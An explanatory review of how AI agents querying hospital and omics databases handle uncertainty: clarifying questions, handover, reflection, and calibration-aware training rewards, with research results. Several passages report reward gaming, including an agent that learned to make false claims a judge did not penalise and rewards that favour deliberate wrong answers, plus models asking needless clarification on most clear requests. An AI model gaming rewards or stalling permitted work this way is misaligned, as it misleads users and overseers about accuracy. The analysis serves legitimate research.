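An agent should ask about an ambiguous request, search for a missing fact, double-check a suspect result, and abstain or hand over when the records lack the answer. All four situations can arise in one run, such as when an agent uses MIMIC-IV to answer the hypothetical question "Did this patient's kidneys recover after surgery?"

1. The patient had two operations, and no search can settle which one the user means. The agent asks. The user means the second, and wants to know whether creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, returned to its earlier level.
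2. The agent doesn't know which codes the database uses for creatinine. The user probably doesn't either, so the agent searches `d_labitems`.
3. The query returns 0.9 mg/dL before the operation, 1.8 after it, and 95 an hour later. Such a jump is implausible in blood. A second query shows that the 95 came from a urine sample, so the agent drops it.
4. The last blood result before discharge is 1.8, and the database contains no later tests. The agent reports that creatinine was still twice its earlier level at discharge, declines to say what happened afterwards, and suggests that a clinician check other records.

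If the agent reported 55% confidence at each of these points, a rule that treated every score below 60% the same way would lead to the right action only once.

The agent may also have several questions it could ask. Lin and colleagues describe a rule that picks the question whose answer would, on average, most reduce the entropy of the user's possible meanings. With $\theta$ for the meaning, $h$ for the run so far and $A_q$ for the user's answer to question $q$, the expected reduction is

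$$I(\theta;A_q\mid h)=H(\theta\mid h)-\mathbb E_{a}\bigl[H(\theta\mid h,q,a)\bigr].$$

If the two operations are equally likely, asking which one the user means gives the agent 1 bit of information. If the agent is 90% sure that "recover" refers to creatinine rather than the end of dialysis, asking what it means gives only 0.47 bits. The agent should ask about the operation first if the choice affects the answer. If creatinine rose only after both operations and the earlier level is the same for each, the agent has no reason to ask which operation the user means.

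### The value of changing course

Let $p_0$ be the chance of success if the agent carries on, $p_i$ the chance if it takes action $i$ instead, and $k_i$ the cost of that action, on a scale where a success is worth 1. The value of intervening is

$$V_i=p_i-p_0-k_i.$$

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version, the intervention advantage, which compares expected utility instead of success. The paper describes two situations with the same 82% risk of failure. A handover can rescue the run in the first, but nobody can rescue it in the second. The table adds invented success rates and a third, less risky case.

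| Situation | Success if the agent carries on | Success if it intervenes | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst knows the codes that the agent can't find | 18% | 70% | 0.05 | +0.47 |
| The record lacks the result, so anyone would be guessing | 18% | 18% | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| The agent has probably understood the question, but could ask | 70% | 95% | 0.02 | +0.23 |

Intervening is worthwhile in the third case, even though the risk of failure is only 30%. In the second case, the risk is 82%, but intervening would be wasteful and the agent should stop. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer scores −1 and stopping scores 0, carrying on in the second case scores an average of −0.64 and handing over scores −0.69.

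Recalibration can't separate the first two cases, because they have the same score and it gives them both the same new one. Chow's rule works when withholding an answer is the only alternative to giving one and always has the same value. Once the agent can also ask, search or hand over, it needs an estimate of what each action would achieve.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, the simulated household, with two small open models. They replayed each run up to a chosen step and then tried every option from there: carrying on, handing over to an expert, and quitting. They used the outcomes to train two versions of one predictor on the same features, one to predict whether the agent would fail and the other to predict how well a handover would turn out. Regret, the average utility lost by not choosing the option that turned out best, was 0.51 for the failure version and 0.09 for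 the handover version.

A high failure score was little help in choosing the next step. When the score was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of situations and quitting was best in 48%. In a related test, calibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but its regret stayed at 0.318.

The researchers then ran 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the helper. A system that handed over when failure seemed likely handed over in 48% of runs and succeeded in 37%. A system trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over in 35% and succeeded in 45%. Handing over every time succeeded in 40%. The system trained on outcomes still scored only 0.03 points per task more than quitting every task at the start, because a failure lost as many points as a success gained.

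The advantage also depends on having a useful intervention. When the only intervention was to have the same model check its work, regret fell by 0.03 on mathematics problems and by 0.02 on questions about several documents, and the second difference was not significant.

None of these tests used biomedical data. A read-only hospital database would suit the replay method, because queries don't change the records and an agent can return to any earlier step. The main expense would be paying analysts or clinicians to complete the questions the agent hands over.

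### Reflection and repair

A simpler approach is to make the agent think again whenever its confidence is low. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, do this without any training:

1. At each step, the agent writes its next action, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a short explanation of its doubts. The confidence and explanation stay in its memory, where they can influence later steps.
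2. If the confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$, usually at least 0.8, the software carries out the action.
3. Otherwise, the software asks the model to address the doubts it listed and collects $N=3$ new proposals. Each distinct action $a$ gets the score

$$S(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}c_k\,\mathbf 1[a_k=a],$$

where $a_k$ is the action in proposal $k$ and $c_k$ is its confidence. The highest score wins.

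4. If even the best score is below $\tau$ and the agent has been working from only its last few steps, it reloads the full history and reflects again.

Suppose two proposals choose the same query with confidences of 0.7 and 0.8, and a third chooses a different query with 0.95. The shared query wins with a score of 0.50, against 0.32 for the other. With three proposals and a threshold of 0.8, any disagreement triggers the fourth step, because two matching proposals can score at most 0.67.

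Zhang, Choubey and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The calibration errors refer to the confidence stated at the last step.

| Method | Success, ALFWorld | Success, WebShop | ECE, ALFWorld | ECE, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Voting among samples | 69.5% | 37.1% | 0.185 | 0.225 |
| Confidence kept in memory | 65.7% | 31.4% | 0.109 | 0.185 |
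| Reflection only | 72.9% | 38.6% | 0.205 | 0.209 |
| Memory and reflection | 74.3% | 42.9% | 0.174 | 0.188 |

Reflection produced most of the gain in success, and keeping doubts in memory produced most of the gain in calibration. Calibration was slightly worse with both than with memory alone. One reason may be that reflection tended to raise confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones, because the agent sometimes became surer of a bad plan after reflecting.

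Reflection would also miss many database errors because it starts only when the agent reports doubt, and an agent that forgets `DISTINCT` may well report 95% confidence. Thinking longer can't reveal which operation the user had in mind, either.

Entropy-triggered repair relies on disagreement among sampled answers instead of stated confidence. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) sample five answers and compute their entropy. If the entropy is above a threshold, they ask the model to reason step by step and use the new answer. Otherwise, they return the most common of the five. They compared this with repairing nothing, repairing everything, and repairing the same number of questions chosen at random. The random comparison separates the benefit of choosing the right questions from the benefit of repair in general. They report that entropy-triggered repair was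 about as accurate as repairing everything and used fewer tokens.

The test used 130 prompts covering school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and formatting instructions, such as listing three colours in a set layout. Entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.68 on mathematics, 0.66 on multiple choice and 0.96 on format. The format result is less impressive than it looks because the software recorded only whether each answer followed the rule, which is also how the researchers graded it. The trigger therefore had direct access to the grade, whereas a hospital has no such check for a new question.

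### Choosing the next medical test

In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) tested their system on MIMIC-IV hospital records from 2,400 patients with appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) or pancreatitis. The records include laboratory results as well as written notes and imaging reports.

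One language model with 7 billion parameters acts as both a hypothesis agent and a decision agent. The hypothesis agent reads what is known so far and gives the most likely diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 10. The decision agent reads the same information plus the hypothesis and its confidence, then either requests a test or makes the final diagnosis. The cycle repeats after each test.

Training alternates between three goals: naming the right disease from partial information, stating an accurate confidence, and choosing tests. For the third goal, the model receives a reward for a correct final diagnosis and a penalty for each test in proportion to the test's price. The decision agent has no fixed confidence threshold for stopping, so it has to learn from experience when to stop.

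| Method | Accuracy, averaged over diseases | Average cost of tests |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained agent | 74.9% | $1,480 |
| Two roles, untrained | 64.5% | $1,522 |
| Two roles, trained | 81.3% | $1,296 |
| Model trained to diagnose from all available results | 92.8% | $3,793 |

Without training, the two-role version did worse than a single agent, so passing a confidence score between roles did not help by itself. Training cut the calibration error from 0.069 to 0.037. The trained agent most often requested an ultrasound for suspected cholecystitis and a CT scan for suspected appendicitis, in line with medical guidelines.

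Bani-Harouni and colleagues measured the benefit of the hypothesis agent by training a version without it. With no penalty for test costs, accuracy was 78.5% without the agent and 82.3% with it, and test costs were almost the same. Removing the agent removes both its proposed diagnosis and its confidence, so the comparison doesn't show how much the confidence contributed.

The setting is also narrower than hospital practice. Every patient had one of the four diseases, so the agent never saw a case where the correct answer was none of them. It could see results only from tests the patient's doctors had ordered, so it could learn to skip their unnecessary tests but not to order better ones they had missed.

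### Asking the user to clarify

One way to decide when to ask is to score the question before the language model sees it. Chadderwala, Das and colleagues, in *SAGE*, present a "semantic ambiguity gate" for health and life-science queries. It combines two scores between 0 and 1:

$$T=100\,(w_E S_E+w_N S_N).$$

$S_E$ measures how many fields the terms could belong to. "Adverse events", for example, has different meanings in clinical care, drug regulation, drug safety and data standards. The software looks up terms in a list of about 70 concepts and uses the rest of the question to narrow their meaning. $S_N$ measures how vague the question's structure is, for example when it uses a verb like "analyze" without naming a study or time period. The combined score usually gives $S_E$ a weight of 0.6 and $S_N$ a weight of 0.4. If the score is above 60, the agent asks a question instead of answering.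 If it is above 30 but no higher than 60, the agent gives a partial answer and points out what is unclear. At 30 or below, it answers in full.

If a question scores 0.4 for its terms and 0.8 for its structure, $T$ is 56 and the agent gives a partial answer, although the wording is very vague. Scores like these caused most of the serious errors. In a test on 30 queries adapted from biomedical benchmarks, trial registries and regulatory documents, SAGE put 63.3% in the right category but recognized only 4 of the 10 highly ambiguous ones. The structure score alone identified all 10, but the published results imply that it also flagged 8 of the other 20.

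One person labelled the queries, and Chadderwala and colleagues did not test whether the gate improved the agent's answers. SAGE also processes the question without the patient's record, so it can't detect ambiguity that appears only after the agent has looked at the data, such as when a patient has had two operations.

*From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) presents EHR-ChatQA, a benchmark that tests agents in whole conversations about hospital records. It contains 366 tasks on small public versions of MIMIC-IV and eICU, with tables and columns renamed because models had memorized the originals. A second language model plays the user, starting with a vague request and revealing details during the conversation. In 286 tasks, the user gradually adds conditions. In the other 80, the user changes the goal based on what the agent finds, such as asking for a generic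 drug after a search for the brand name returns no results.

Each agent attempted every task five times.

| Model | Added conditions: average success | At least one of five | All five | Changed goal: average success | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 96.5% | 57.7% | 35.8% | 66.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3% | 91.3% | 47.6% | 30.0% | 65.0% | 3.8% |
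| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 87.1% | 35.3% | 28.5% | 53.8% | 11.2% |

The agents ran at temperature 0, so Lee, Chay and colleagues attribute the variation to the simulated user's wording. Of the failures they examined on tasks that an agent sometimes solved, 75% involved faulty SQL, usually because the agent had dropped a condition from earlier in the conversation. In one example, the user asked about patients with diabetes and then "what about their age, specifically over 65?" The agent dropped the diabetes condition and queried all patients.

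o4-mini succeeded less often in attempts with more exchanges, even within the same task. Each exchange may be another chance to lose track of a condition, or conversations may grow longer once something has gone wrong. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may keep track of conditions better.

EHR-ChatQA provides little information about unnecessary clarifying questions because its users always start with vague requests. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) studied general office tasks and found that models asked for clarification on 82–93% of requests that were already clear.

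Real clinicians' questions fall between these extremes. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (*Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, 2026) analysed conversations in which 21 health professionals queried MIMIC-IV. The agent asked for clarification after 40 of 161 questions that users wrote themselves (24.8%), but after only 1 of 56 prepared questions. The most common reason was that the user had not fully defined the group of patients. About 64% of the exchanges concerned clinical or database knowledge, such as how to define a measure. Most took a single round to resolve.

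The 24.8% is how often the agent asked, not an independent count of ambiguous questions. The agent may have missed some, as the checkers in SCARE often did. Suppose that a quarter of questions really are ambiguous and that the agent would guess the meaning of those correctly half the time. Asking about every question would then prevent one wrong answer for every eight interruptions, while asking only about the ambiguous ones would prevent one for every two.

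### Handing over to a person

An agent should hand a decision to a person when the person's chance of doing better justifies the time it takes. That depends on the person's likely error as well as the agent's uncertainty. Lin and colleagues describe learning to defer, which trains a system on the expected errors of both the model and the expert. The system hands over when the model's expected loss is greater than the expert's loss plus a penalty for asking. The choice of expert also matters, since a physician might be the right person to decide what counts as kidney recovery but a poor judge of an SQL join, which needs a data analyst.

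Often, though, the agent gives an answer with a confidence score and leaves the user to decide whether to check it. The score then helps only if it improves that decision. None of the evaluations of the systems above showed confidence scores to clinicians and measured what they did next. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues warn that users may treat high confidence as a guarantee.

In a study by Lee, Yoo and colleagues, fourteen physicians, most with little knowledge of SQL, used both a conversational system and one that answered each question in a single turn. Ten trusted the conversational system's results more, and four trusted both equally. The average usability score was 85.9 out of 100 for the conversational system and 68.2 for the single-turn system. Physicians disliked being unable to check or refine the single-turn results with follow-up questions.

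These ratings don't show whether the physicians trusted the right answers. The comparison also changed the whole interface, and it didn't test a displayed confidence score. If conversation raises trust more than it raises accuracy, users will accept more wrong answers.

Even an informative confidence score can fail to reduce errors. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong. Without scores, a clinician glances at every answer and catches 10 errors. With scores, the clinician carefully studies the low-confidence answers, which include 20 of the errors, and catches 10, but accepts every high-confidence answer unread. In both cases 20 errors remain, although the scores may have saved time. A trial to measure the effect in practice would have to randomly assign clinicians to see the scores or not, and count both the wrong answers they accept and the right ones they reject.

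## Training an agent on its own uncertainty

Developers can also make uncertainty part of the reward when they train an agent with reinforcement learning. Such a reward can teach the agent either to report its real chance of being right or to sound sure. In the main test on structured biomedical data, Stoisser and colleagues rewarded a multi-omics agent for sounding sure. The agent's summaries became far more accurate, but its uncertainty scores barely improved at distinguishing accurate summaries from inaccurate ones.

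### A reward for sounding sure and a reward for calibration

Stoisser and colleagues reward the inverse of perplexity, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens:

$$R_{\mathrm{conf}}=\frac{1}{\mathrm{PPL}}.$$

The formula has no term for whether the text is correct. In the invented potassium example, the wrong answer of 4.1 would score 0.84, while the right answer of 3.2 would score only 0.77.

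A proper scoring rule, by contrast, depends on the outcome and gives the best average score to an honest probability. The Brier score is one such rule and the logarithmic score is another. With the logarithmic score, a model that states confidence $c$ earns $\log c$ if its answer is right and $\log(1-c)$ if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

$$p\log c+(1-p)\log(1-c).$$

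The slope of this expression, $p/c-(1-p)/(1-c)$, is positive below $c=p$ and negative above it, so the reward is highest at $c=p$. The table shows the rewards for a model that is right 60% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.60 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| 0.80 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.78 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | −3.00 | −1.23 |

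Under a logarithmic scoring rule, an agent that claims 95% confidence instead of 60% gains 0.46 points for each right answer but loses an extra 2.08 for each wrong one. Training with this score requires knowing which answers were right, whereas perplexity needs no labels.

### Rewarding Doubt

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B with the logarithmic score. The model answers a question, then writes a confidence from 0 to 10. Software checks the answer and computes the reward. Confidences that correspond to probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 are first moved slightly inwards, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Training treats the answer as fixed and changes only how the model writes the confidence, so it should not affect accuracy. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 63.1% before and after training.

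| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used for training) | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| MedQA (medical exam, no training) | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 |
| CommonsenseQA (no training) | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 |

This training improved discrimination as well as calibration, whereas isotonic regression corrects confidence scores without reordering them. A separate classifier that reads the model's internal state was just as well calibrated on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.019, but did worse on the medical exam, with an ECE of 0.210 and an AUROC of 0.551. The ability to express doubt therefore carried over from trivia to medicine better than the classifier did, but only partly, and calibration on CommonsenseQA did not improve.

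Bani-Harouni and colleagues also used this reward to train the diagnostic agent described earlier. They applied it to the agent's working diagnosis after each new test result. They trained the agent on one goal at a time because training on all of them at once was less stable. That agent is the closest example of a proper scoring rule used in a multi-step medical task, although it wrote no SQL.

### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

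When a model chooses both its answer and its confidence, a scoring rule for confidence can reward deliberate mistakes. A model that writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated and gets the best possible score. A model that gives its best answers and is right 60% of the time scores worse, because it cannot predict with certainty which of them are right.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by adding a point for a correct answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

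$$R=Y-(c-Y)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states its true probability $p$, the average reward works out as $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its probability honestly.

The logarithmic score lacks this protection because its penalties have no upper limit. The table compares an honest attempt with a deliberate mistake at zero confidence.

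| Reward | Honest attempt, 60% likely to be right | Deliberate mistake, confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.24 | 0 |
| Logarithmic score alone | −0.67 | 0 |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | −0.07 | 0 |
| Correctness + Brier score (RLCR) | 0.36 | 0 |

When the reward is correctness plus the logarithmic score, a deliberate mistake has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Many database agents are below that level on hard questions, so a developer who wants to train queries and confidence together should combine correctness with the Brier score instead.

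Damani and colleagues tested RLCR with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two thirds of the questions, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing. The test is therefore somewhat similar to querying an incomplete patient record.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
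|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR gave almost the same accuracy as the ordinary reward and much better calibration. Prompting alone helped little. Telling the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar question sets, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.21, which is far too high for a rule such as "answer only above 90%".

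Damani and colleagues' proof describes the best possible model, but real training can get stuck before reaching it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training a model for accuracy and calibration together can push its parameters in conflicting directions, and proposes training the two separately. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes runs in which a small model's average confidence stayed near 0.1 for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. The model kept writing "10" on a scale from 0 to 100 alongside explanations that expressed certainty, probably because it had misread the scale as running from 0 to 10. Most answers were wrong early in training, so the low number earned a higher reward and the misreading persisted.

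Another problem comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm that both RLCR and the multi-omics agent use. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question. An attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

and training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely. Suppose all four attempts at a hard question are wrong and earn −0.9, −0.8, −0.6 and −0.1, with smaller penalties for less confident errors. The last attempt is above the average of −0.6, so training reinforces a wrong answer. *ConfClip* (2025) warns that a model can learn to give wrong answers with low confidence in this way, and limits the range of the rewards to weaken the effect.

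### Confidence as the only reward

Some researchers have tried to train models without correct answers by rewarding confidence alone. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. Their method, Intuitor, replaces the usual reward with the model's "self-certainty", a measure of how far its token probabilities are from an even spread. This is attractive in biology, where checking an answer can require a laboratory experiment.

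In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on mathematics with three confidence rewards. Performance typically rose for about 20 training steps, then declined and eventually fell below its starting level. One of the rewards was the average log-probability of the tokens, which is the negative logarithm of perplexity and so ranks any set of answers in the same order as the multi-omics agent's confidence reward.

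Even the early gain came mostly from better formatting. Among 496 mathematics answers from one model, the number in the wrong format fell from 67 to 3 in the first 20 steps, while the number of correct answers, counted regardless of format, went from 291 to 289. After 40 steps, the detailed counts add up to 261 correct answers. (The paper gives a total of 235, which appears to be the number of wrong answers.) Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of mind, also became rarer. A model that had already trained extensively on mathematics kept improving, but models tuned to follow instructions gained little.

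He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the pattern as sharpening, in which training amplifies whatever the model already prefers. Their simplest case rewards each attempt that matches the majority answer. If the majority answer has probability $p$, fully optimizing against one round of votes would raise it to

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p},$$

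where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for changing the model. With $\beta=1$, an answer at 60% would go to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Actual training moves only part of the way at each step, but the direction is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward, its main answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became surer of the answer it already preferred.

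All five confidence rewards eventually led to decline, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. How training failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding the average log-probability led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says that rewards based on a model's own confidence can help when the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and its confidence tracks correctness on the task. Qwen meets both conditions to some extent on school mathematics. A model that habitually counts rows instead of patients would fail the second condition, and training on its confidence would reinforce the error.

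Unlike in these experiments, confidence is only part of the multi-omics agent's reward. But researchers disagree about whether to reward or penalize low perplexity. *SCARL* (2026) cites work that adds a bonus for high perplexity to encourage a model to explore unusual solutions.

### How the multi-omics agent learns

Stoisser and colleagues, from the drug company Novo Nordisk and the University of Oxford, built their agent on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. The agent uses the SQL, Python and schema tools described earlier. They tested it on MLOmics, which has 45 tables of mostly raw cancer measurements, and on a proprietary database with more than 2,000 tables that also includes summary statistics.

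For each database, the researchers wrote 100 tasks, using 80 for training and 20 for testing. One task is to find the number of patients with a given cancer, their median survival time and the share who died. Another is to find the 20 genes whose activity is most closely associated with survival.

The reward for a run has three terms:

- The code reward depends on $x$, the number of queries and programs that ran without error. It is $\min\bigl(1,\log(10x+1)/\log 31\bigr)$, which gives 0.70 for one success and 1 for three or more.
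- The judge reward is $R_{\mathrm{judge}}=\min(k/20,1)$, where $k$ is the number of relevant facts in the run that the data support. A separate language model, o4-mini, does the counting.
- The confidence reward is the inverse perplexity of the final summary.

Stoisser and colleagues compared five schedules for adding the confidence reward over 100 training steps. In all five schedules, the agent received the code reward plus four times the judge reward.

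| Schedule | Weight of the confidence reward |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Fixed | 1/3 throughout |
| Two-phase | 0 for the first 50 steps, then 1/3 |
| Stepwise | 2 on every tenth step, otherwise 0 |
| Adaptive | $2\alpha$, where $\alpha=\exp\bigl(-50(R_{\mathrm{judge}}-0.5)^2\bigr)$ |

The paper describes the adaptive schedule as a way to encourage exploration first, add confidence gradually, and then phase it out before the summaries become generic. But the formula depends on the number of facts in each run, not on the training step, so it also sets a target. The table shows the effect for a summary with a confidence reward of 0.8.

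| Supported facts | Judge reward × 4 | $\alpha$ | Confidence bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 3.60 |
| 15 | 3.0 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 3.07 |
| 18 | 3.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.60 |

The reward schedule gives a run with 10 facts more reward than a run with 15 and the same reward as a run with 18. The trained agent's summaries contained about 10 claims on cancer data and 9 on internal data. The match could be a coincidence, because the facts in a run are not the same as the claims in its summary, but the schedule may have taught the agent how much to write as well as how confident to be.

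After training, the agent answers a new request in three steps:

1. It makes five independent runs.
2. Software computes the CoCoA score, which combines perplexity with disagreement between summaries, and retrieval uncertainty, which measures disagreement about tables.
3. If the two scores add up to more than a threshold of $2\kappa$, the agent abstains. Otherwise, it delivers the summary with the lowest perplexity, along with both scores.

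The researchers left CoCoA and retrieval uncertainty out of the main training reward because both require repeated runs. Training took about 22 hours on a single graphics processor.

### More correct claims, but little better ranking

The baseline is a SQL agent running on o4-mini, with no training on these tasks and no uncertainty estimate. Its results, like the others, come from the 20 test tasks for each database.

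| System | Claims per summary | Correct claims | Share correct | CoCoA score | PRR of CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer: baseline | 5.4 | 3.6 | 67% | – | – |
| Cancer: before training | 2.4 | 1.5 | 63% | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Cancer: after training | 10.2 | 8.4 | 82% | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Cancer: with filter | 10.5 | 9.9 | 94% | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Internal: baseline | 4.5 | 3.0 | 67% | – | – |
| Internal: before training | 1.5 | 0.9 | 60% | 0.45 | 0.39 |
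| Internal: after training | 9.3 | 7.2 | 84% | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Internal: with filter | 9.3 | 8.4 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Correct claims rose from 3.6 to 9.9 on cancer data and from 3.0 to 8.4 on internal data. Most of the increase came from training. The share of correct claims also rose, so the agent did not simply write more. Usefulness improved less on cancer data, where the judge found 4.5 claims per summary useful, compared with 2.0 for the baseline.

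On cancer data, training nearly halved the average CoCoA uncertainty score, from 0.47 to 0.25. But the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how well the score ranks summaries by accuracy, rose only from 0.37 to 0.38. The agent became more confident overall but hardly better at showing which summaries to doubt. Some of the fall in CoCoA is automatic, because training rewards low perplexity and perplexity is one of CoCoA's two factors.

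PRR rose by about a fifth in the paper's tables, from 0.37 to 0.45 and from 0.39 to 0.47, although the paper's discussion says it roughly doubled. Each value has a reported uncertainty of 0.08 or 0.09, so the increase could be due to chance. The final values also come after filtering, which may have changed which summaries the score had to rank.

The accuracy figures depend heavily on o4-mini, which supplied the training reward and then graded the test. An agent trained for 100 steps on one judge's scores may learn what that judge accepts. Stoisser and colleagues checked for this by comparing o4-mini's scores with those of people on 40 requests (a correlation of 0.64) and with those of weaker language models (0.62). All the judges ranked the training schedules in the same order. These results make it unlikely that the improvement is purely an artefact of the judge. But a correlation of 0.64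 leaves more than half of the variation in human scores unexplained, so the check doesn't confirm that 94% of the claims were correct.

### The effect of the confidence reward

The strongest evidence for the confidence reward comes from removing it.

| Training | Internal: claims | Share correct | CoCoA | PRR | Cancer: claims | Share correct | CoCoA | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 60% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 2.4 | 63% | 0.47 | 0.37 |
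| Zero | 5.2 | 27% | 0.51 | 0.35 | 5.5 | 33% | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Fixed | 4.5 | 64% | 0.13 | 0.33 | 5.2 | 65% | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Two-phase | 6.0 | 67% | 0.15 | 0.39 | 6.8 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Stepwise | 8.3 | 75% | 0.22 | 0.32 | 9.0 | 78% | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Adaptive | 9.3 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.47 | 10.5 | 94% | 0.19 | 0.45 |

When the agent was trained without the confidence reward, only 27% of its claims on internal data were correct, less than half the share before training. It had learned to make roughly four false claims per summary. This is consistent with the judge reward, which adds points for supported facts but doesn't subtract any for false claims. Adding even a small, fixed confidence reward raised the share of correct claims to 64%.

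One plausible explanation is that the confidence reward favours copying numbers from the query results. The model can predict a number almost perfectly when it appears there, whereas an invented number is harder to predict and raises perplexity. Low perplexity would then be a rough sign that a claim comes from the data. If so, a direct penalty for unsupported claims might work as well or better. Stoisser and colleagues did not test one, so their results show that this reward needed a counterweight, but not that the counterweight had to be uncertainty. In EHR-RobustGym, Qiao and colleagues rewarded justified abstention without a confidence term, and a small model improved greatly after this training.

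Low average uncertainty did not guarantee accuracy. The agent trained on the fixed schedule had the lowest CoCoA uncertainty scores in the study, 0.13 and 0.14, but was one of the least accurate. Only about 65% of its claims were correct, hardly more than before training, and its PRR was lower than the untrained agent's.

The comparison between schedules probably exaggerates the advantage of the adaptive one. The adaptive schedule's row repeats the results with the filter, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the other rows also include filtering. If they don't, the fair comparison on cancer data is 82% for adaptive and 78% for stepwise. The schedules also differ in both the size and timing of the confidence reward, and the paper reports no repeated training runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

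Using a confidence reward mattered more than which type was used. On internal data, the share of useful claims was 78% with perplexity, 76% with either entropy or variation in the tables consulted, and 72% with CoCoA. CoCoA gave the highest PRR, at 0.50, but used 2.6 times as many resources as perplexity.

### A filter with contradictory thresholds

The filter raised the share of correct claims from 84% to 90% on internal data, but the agent answered fewer requests. Stoisser and colleagues report three thresholds for this dataset.

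| $\kappa$ | Requests answered | Share of useful claims | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95% | 72% | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 78% | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 85% | 0.50 |

The headline results on internal data match the middle row exactly, so they appear to cover only 70% of requests. For every 100 requests, the trained agent would deliver about 720 correct claims and 210 wrong ones without the filter, compared with about 590 correct and 60 wrong at 70% coverage. Losing about 130 correct claims to avoid about 150 wrong ones is worthwhile if a false biomarker could lead to months of wasted laboratory work. The figure of 8.4 correct claims per summary counts only delivered summaries, and the average across all requests would be about 5.9.

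The table also contradicts the stated rule. If the agent abstains when its total uncertainty exceeds $2\kappa$, raising $\kappa$ should increase coverage, but in the table coverage falls as $\kappa$ rises. With $\kappa=0.2$, the limit would be 0.4. Total uncertainty on internal data averaged 0.92 before filtering, so the agent would probably refuse most requests, yet the table gives a coverage of 95%. The figures would make sense if $\kappa$ were a minimum confidence. Anyone reusing the filter should set the threshold from scratch on their own data, as the original researchers did by inspecting validation examples.

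### Survival predictions that started below chance

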